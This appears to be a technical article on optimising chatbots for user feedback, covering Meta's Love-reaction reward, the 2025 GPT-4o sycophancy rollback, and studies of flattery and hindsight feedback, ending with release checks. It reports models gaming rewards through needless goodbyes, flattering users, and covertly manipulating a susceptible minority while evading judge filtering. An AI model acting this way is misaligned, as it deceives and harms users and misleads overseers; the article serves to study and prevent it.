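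The team trained a classifier on one million replies, of which 100,000 had received a Love reaction. About one reply in a thousand receives one, so finding that many takes about 100 million replies. The classifier read up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the reply, and returned the probability of a Love reaction. This probability was on a rebalanced scale, because Love reactions were 100 times as common in the training data as in the product.

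On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier had an AUC of 0.85, so it ranked a random reply with a Love reaction above a random reply without one 85% of the time. The two replies come from different conversations. Suppose 80% of Love reactions occur in companionship chats, which make up 10% of traffic. A classifier that gave every companionship chat the same high score and everything else the same low score would also reach 0.85, without using the reply's content.

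Han and colleagues tested separately whether labels from unrelated conversations can teach a model to rank replies to the same prompt. They took a public set of votes on helpfulness, discarded one reply from each pair at random, and labelled the other as a winner or loser. A model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. This is encouraging, but the experiment left out the main difficulty with Love reactions, which is that a model can predict the label from the type of conversation. That wasn't possible in the experiment because each conversation was equally likely to supply a winner or a loser.

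The classifier was much better at predicting how a whole model would do. Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in Love reactions in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. None of the ten was trained directly on Love reactions, so the result doesn't show whether the score stays reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

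#### Three weightings

The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter model using three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and Love reactions. For each prompt, the policy generated four replies, and the team trained it on the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on Love reactions. The table gives Love reactions per million replies, calculated from the published rates.

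| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. Each version answered at least a million prompts. For events this rare, the standard error of a count is close to its square root, so we can test the moderate version's gain with

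$$z=\frac{1{,}097-1{,}000}{\sqrt{1{,}097+1{,}000}}\approx 2.1$$

A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1% to 19%. For the aggressive version, z is 5.9 and the interval runs from 19% to 37%.

This test treats every reply as independent, but Meta assigned users to versions, and a user who gives one heart is likely to give more. If each user receives m replies and the correlation between reactions from the same user is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

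$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten replies per user, a correlation of 0.02 would make the moderate version's 9.7% gain statistically insignificant, so that gain could be due to chance. The aggressive version's 28% gain would remain significant at any correlation up to about 0.88.

Both figures measure the reaction that training targeted. They show that the method increases Love reactions, but not that the replies served users better. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they correlated with retention, but published no retention figures from the test.

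#### The cost in helpfulness

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, whose zero point is arbitrary, so the gaps between scores are more informative. If the published averages are on the original scale, a typical reply from the moderate version would win 48% of helpfulness votes against the baseline, and one from the aggressive version would win 44%, where 50% would mean no loss.

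The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering such cases from its training data helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

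The aggressive version also started ending conversations for no reason. One user who typed gibberish several times received a goodbye each time. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This happened because Love reactions in the training data, like thumbs-up, often came at the end of a chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction.

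The goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in Love reactions. The aggressive version produced about 20,800 more replies with "bye" per million than the baseline. If each had an extra 0.1% chance of a Love reaction, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional reactions. The rest would have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. Removing every needless goodbye would therefore eliminate the obvious symptom but leave most of the training's effect in place.

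The goodbyes may have arisen partly because each reward model had its own prompts, so replies to the Love prompts received no helpfulness reward. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, counting the Love score only when a reply is helpful enough. Suppose a user says hello, and a friendly question scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.02 for Love, while a goodbye scores −1.0 and 0.06. The Love score alone favours the goodbye, but requiring a helpfulness score of at least 1.0 would rule it out and leave the question.

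### When two reward models disagree

Nie and colleagues, who develop Meta's AI characters, had a different kind of failure with version 12 of their model. They had two reward models, one trained on conversations from ordinary users and the other on conversations from internal testers. Before each release, they measured how often each reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's.

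For successful releases, the win rate was typically between 50% and 65%. For version 12, it was 70.7% on the reward model for user traffic but only 43.7% on the internal one. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use the product, barely changed (+0.05%). The previous version had raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.47%.

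Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the policy to produce text on which the user-traffic reward model was unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the ceiling. These rates correspond to gaps of 0.41 and 0.62 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Version 12's win rate of 70.7% corresponds to a gap of 0.88, about twice the target.

The next three versions kept to the limit, and engagement rose again. But the limit is based on a single failure, and the team also changed its data and annotation guidelines after version 12, partly to reduce that version's heavy use of emojis. The results don't show whether 66% would be dangerous, or whether another product would need a different limit. The disagreement between the two reward models is a more convincing warning sign. The internal model scored the old version higher, and the A/B test largely confirmed that ranking.

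A limit on each release doesn't limit the total change. If five successive releases each win 60% of comparisons with the one before, and the gaps add up, the last will win 88% against the original. The limit on each release makes sense because the team collects new votes and updates its reward models between releases. Without updates, the reward models quickly became less accurate on new votes. One trained on data up to September 2024 chose the winner in 72.5% of pairs from its latest batch of votes, but in only 57.2% of pairs from the October batch. Training on the October votes raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%.

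#### Using user signals only to select examples

After version 12, Nie and colleagues used predicted clicks only to help choose among candidate replies, not in reinforcement learning. They trained the model to imitate the best reply to each prompt if its score was high enough.

One round of choosing the best of four replies can make any particular reply at most four times as likely. Five rounds can make it at most 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely, so selection is safer only if it happens rarely. Meta AI's training on Love reactions also picked the best of four replies, but over roughly 10,000 training steps. If a program picked a reply containing "bye" whenever one of the four had it, one round would raise the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8%, and a second would raise it to 11%. The aggressive version stopped at 2.8% after many rounds, so the KL penalty and the other rewards probably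 held it back.

Correcting the reward model doesn't always stop an unwanted behavior either. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the conversations used as prompts, because a policy tends to copy the style of earlier turns. They now clean the prompts as well, and compare the length, formatting and emoji use of accepted and rejected replies throughout training.

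### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

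OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, more detailed post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that went into the update together, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changes involving memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

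Changes that pass testing separately can still fail in combination. Suppose an honest reply and a flattering one are equally likely before training, the main reward scores the honest one 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. Training then gives the honest reply a probability of 99%. If a change shifts the scores by 0.2 in favour of the flattering reply, the honest one still gets 95%, and a tester may not notice. Three such changes together put the flattering reply 0.1 ahead, and the honest reply's probability drops to 27%.

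These numbers are invented. OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed, but it said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. The case is therefore good evidence that thumbs data can contribute to flattery, but not that thumbs data alone caused the problem.

#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally showed good results, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well on these measures, much as new versions of Meta AI did when Meta counted Love reactions.

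The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add a trial phase that users could opt into. In the first post, it had said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. OpenAI made these commitments in 2025, and both posts were written too early to show whether they worked.

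Developers can easily build a basic test for flattery. They ask the model each question twice, stating opposite opinions as the user, and count how often it agrees with both. This would catch a model that changes its answer to match the user's opinion, but not one that praises every plan users propose.

### Why approval favours flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined flattery in personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They found that the 11 language models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate in one of the three datasets is 0%, and no relative increase over zero is possible. That dataset consists of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and includes only posts for which the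 community's verdict was yes. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those cases. This selection sets the human rate at 0%, so the comparison makes people look stricter than they usually are.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to affirm them or not.

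| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The live chat produced the smallest effects, but they are the most realistic. The experiments measured what people felt and intended soon after the advice, so we don't know how many failed to apologise because of it. Neither a warm style nor the supposed author made a significant difference to these two outcomes. Developers therefore can't fix the problem just by making replies less gushing, and a test that tracks only cheerful language could miss a calm reply that endorses bad behaviour.

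People nonetheless preferred the flattering replies, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In their 2025 preprint, which covers two of the three experiments, Cheng and colleagues report that people in both rated the quality of flattering replies 9% higher. In the live chat, the gap was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation in ratings of about 1.4 points. If the ratings are roughly normal, there is about a 59% chance that a random user of the flattering chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the other one.

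That is a mild preference, but training can turn it into a strong one. A reward model fitted to such comparisons would score the flattering reply 0.36 higher. If the two replies started out equally likely and β = 0.1, the trained policy would choose the flattering one 97% of the time. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, so the 97% is calculated rather than observed. It suggests that developers should worry about flattery even if users favour it only slightly.

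#### Manipulating a few susceptible users

Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to such tactics. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by an LLM judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

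If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a susceptible user. If manipulation raised approval in that group from 60% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.6 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement.

The researchers simulated the users and decided in advance which would reward manipulation, so the experiment shows what training can produce when such users exist, not how common they are in a real product. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery still had its effects after they controlled for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, which suggests that a milder problem affects far more people.

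### Asking after the outcome is known

Users often rate advice before they find out whether it was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, let the evaluator see what happened next before giving feedback. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, while the customer has to ask. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable product was $600 is worth 0.75.

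An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes after the conversation, whereas a later one depends on what actually happens. We can write the two as

$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(s\mid\text{conversation})}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s)}[U(s)]$$

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has an 8K screen, and U is the purchase's value to the customer. The belief b comes from the customer, and P comes from a separate simulator.

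Suppose the customer wants an 8K screen and none of the three televisions has one. If the chatbot falsely claims that one does, and she is 90% sure the claim is true, she expects a value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 from buying it at the lowest price. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. Once she has the television at home, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer is better.

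This can work even if the simulator isn't perfectly accurate. Its mistakes add noise, but as long as it has no access to what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't get a higher reward by making a false claim more persuasive. Giving the simulator the conversation could remove this protection.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each task, with a larger Llama model playing both the customer and the simulator. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. When the evaluator learned part of the outcome before giving feedback, both rose and the true value ended above zero. When the evaluator learned the complete outcome, satisfaction and true value matched even more closely. Immediate feedback also reduced the true value of advice on restaurants and university courses,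 while feedback after the outcome raised it.

They then tested the shopping chatbots on general benchmarks for truthfulness, invented facts, flattery and privacy. The chatbots trained with hindsight did better than those trained on immediate feedback, which did worse than the original model. Human participants in an online study also made better choices with the hindsight version and were more satisfied with it.

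These are good results, but shopping for a product with a known list of features is an easy case. In a deployed chatbot, the developer would have to use evidence such as whether users returned their purchases, whether code ran, or how users answered a follow-up question a few days later. Few people will answer that question, and those who do may not be typical. Some outcomes never become clear. A man who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise to his brother can't find out what would have happened if he had apologised.

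Waiting months isn't practical. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies than Love reactions. The best compromise is probably an outcome that appears within hours or days and depends mainly on the advice.

### Checks before and after release

Developers can run most of the useful checks before any user sees the new policy. The following order puts the cheaper ones first.

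1. Test the reward model on users whose feedback it has never seen, using data from after the training period. Han and colleagues split their data by date but not by user, so the same enthusiastic person could appear in both sets. If accuracy is much lower for new users, the model has probably learned the habits of particular people. If it is lower for later data, as with Meta's AI characters, the developer needs fresh votes.

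2. Check calibration, which means comparing predicted rates with actual ones after undoing any rebalancing. If the classifier gives 100,000 replies a 0.2% chance of a thumbs-up, about 200 should receive one, give or take 28. If only 120 do, the score is too high. The developer should repeat this for each type of conversation, and again on the new policy's replies once a few users have seen them.

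3. Measure the correlation between score and length among replies to the same prompt. Han and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.10, which is low but not harmless. If reply lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, choosing the best of four would add about 5 words per round, or 50 over ten rounds if nothing else held length back. Length changed by no more than 2% in their experiment, yet goodbyes multiplied, so the developer should also track phrases, emojis, questions and agreement with the user. Paraphrase tests can reveal further dependence on wording.

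4. Score the new policy with two reward models trained on different people's feedback, and use only one of them for training. A large disagreement, or an unusually high win rate on either, is a reason to stop and collect new votes. Two models trained on the same clicks are a weaker check because they share the same biases. For example, if people give hearts to goodbyes, both models will learn to reward them.

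5. Run a back-test on past releases by comparing the scores that the reward model gives them with their results in A/B tests. The set should include releases that failed and, if possible, some that came from training on a similar score. Ten successful releases can't show whether the reward model would have caught a version 12.

6. Run a live test on an outcome that training didn't target, such as whether users solved their problem, returned a purchase or came back a month later. The developer should assign and analyse users rather than replies, and let experienced testers block the release even if the numbers are good. If 30% of users normally come back, detecting a drop of one percentage point takes about 34,000 users in each group. Harm to a minority is much harder to find in the average. If the rate falls from 30% to 20% among 2% of users, the overall rate falls by 0.2 points, and detecting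 that would take about 840,000 users in each group. If the developer can identify the affected users and analyse them separately, about 15,000 are enough.
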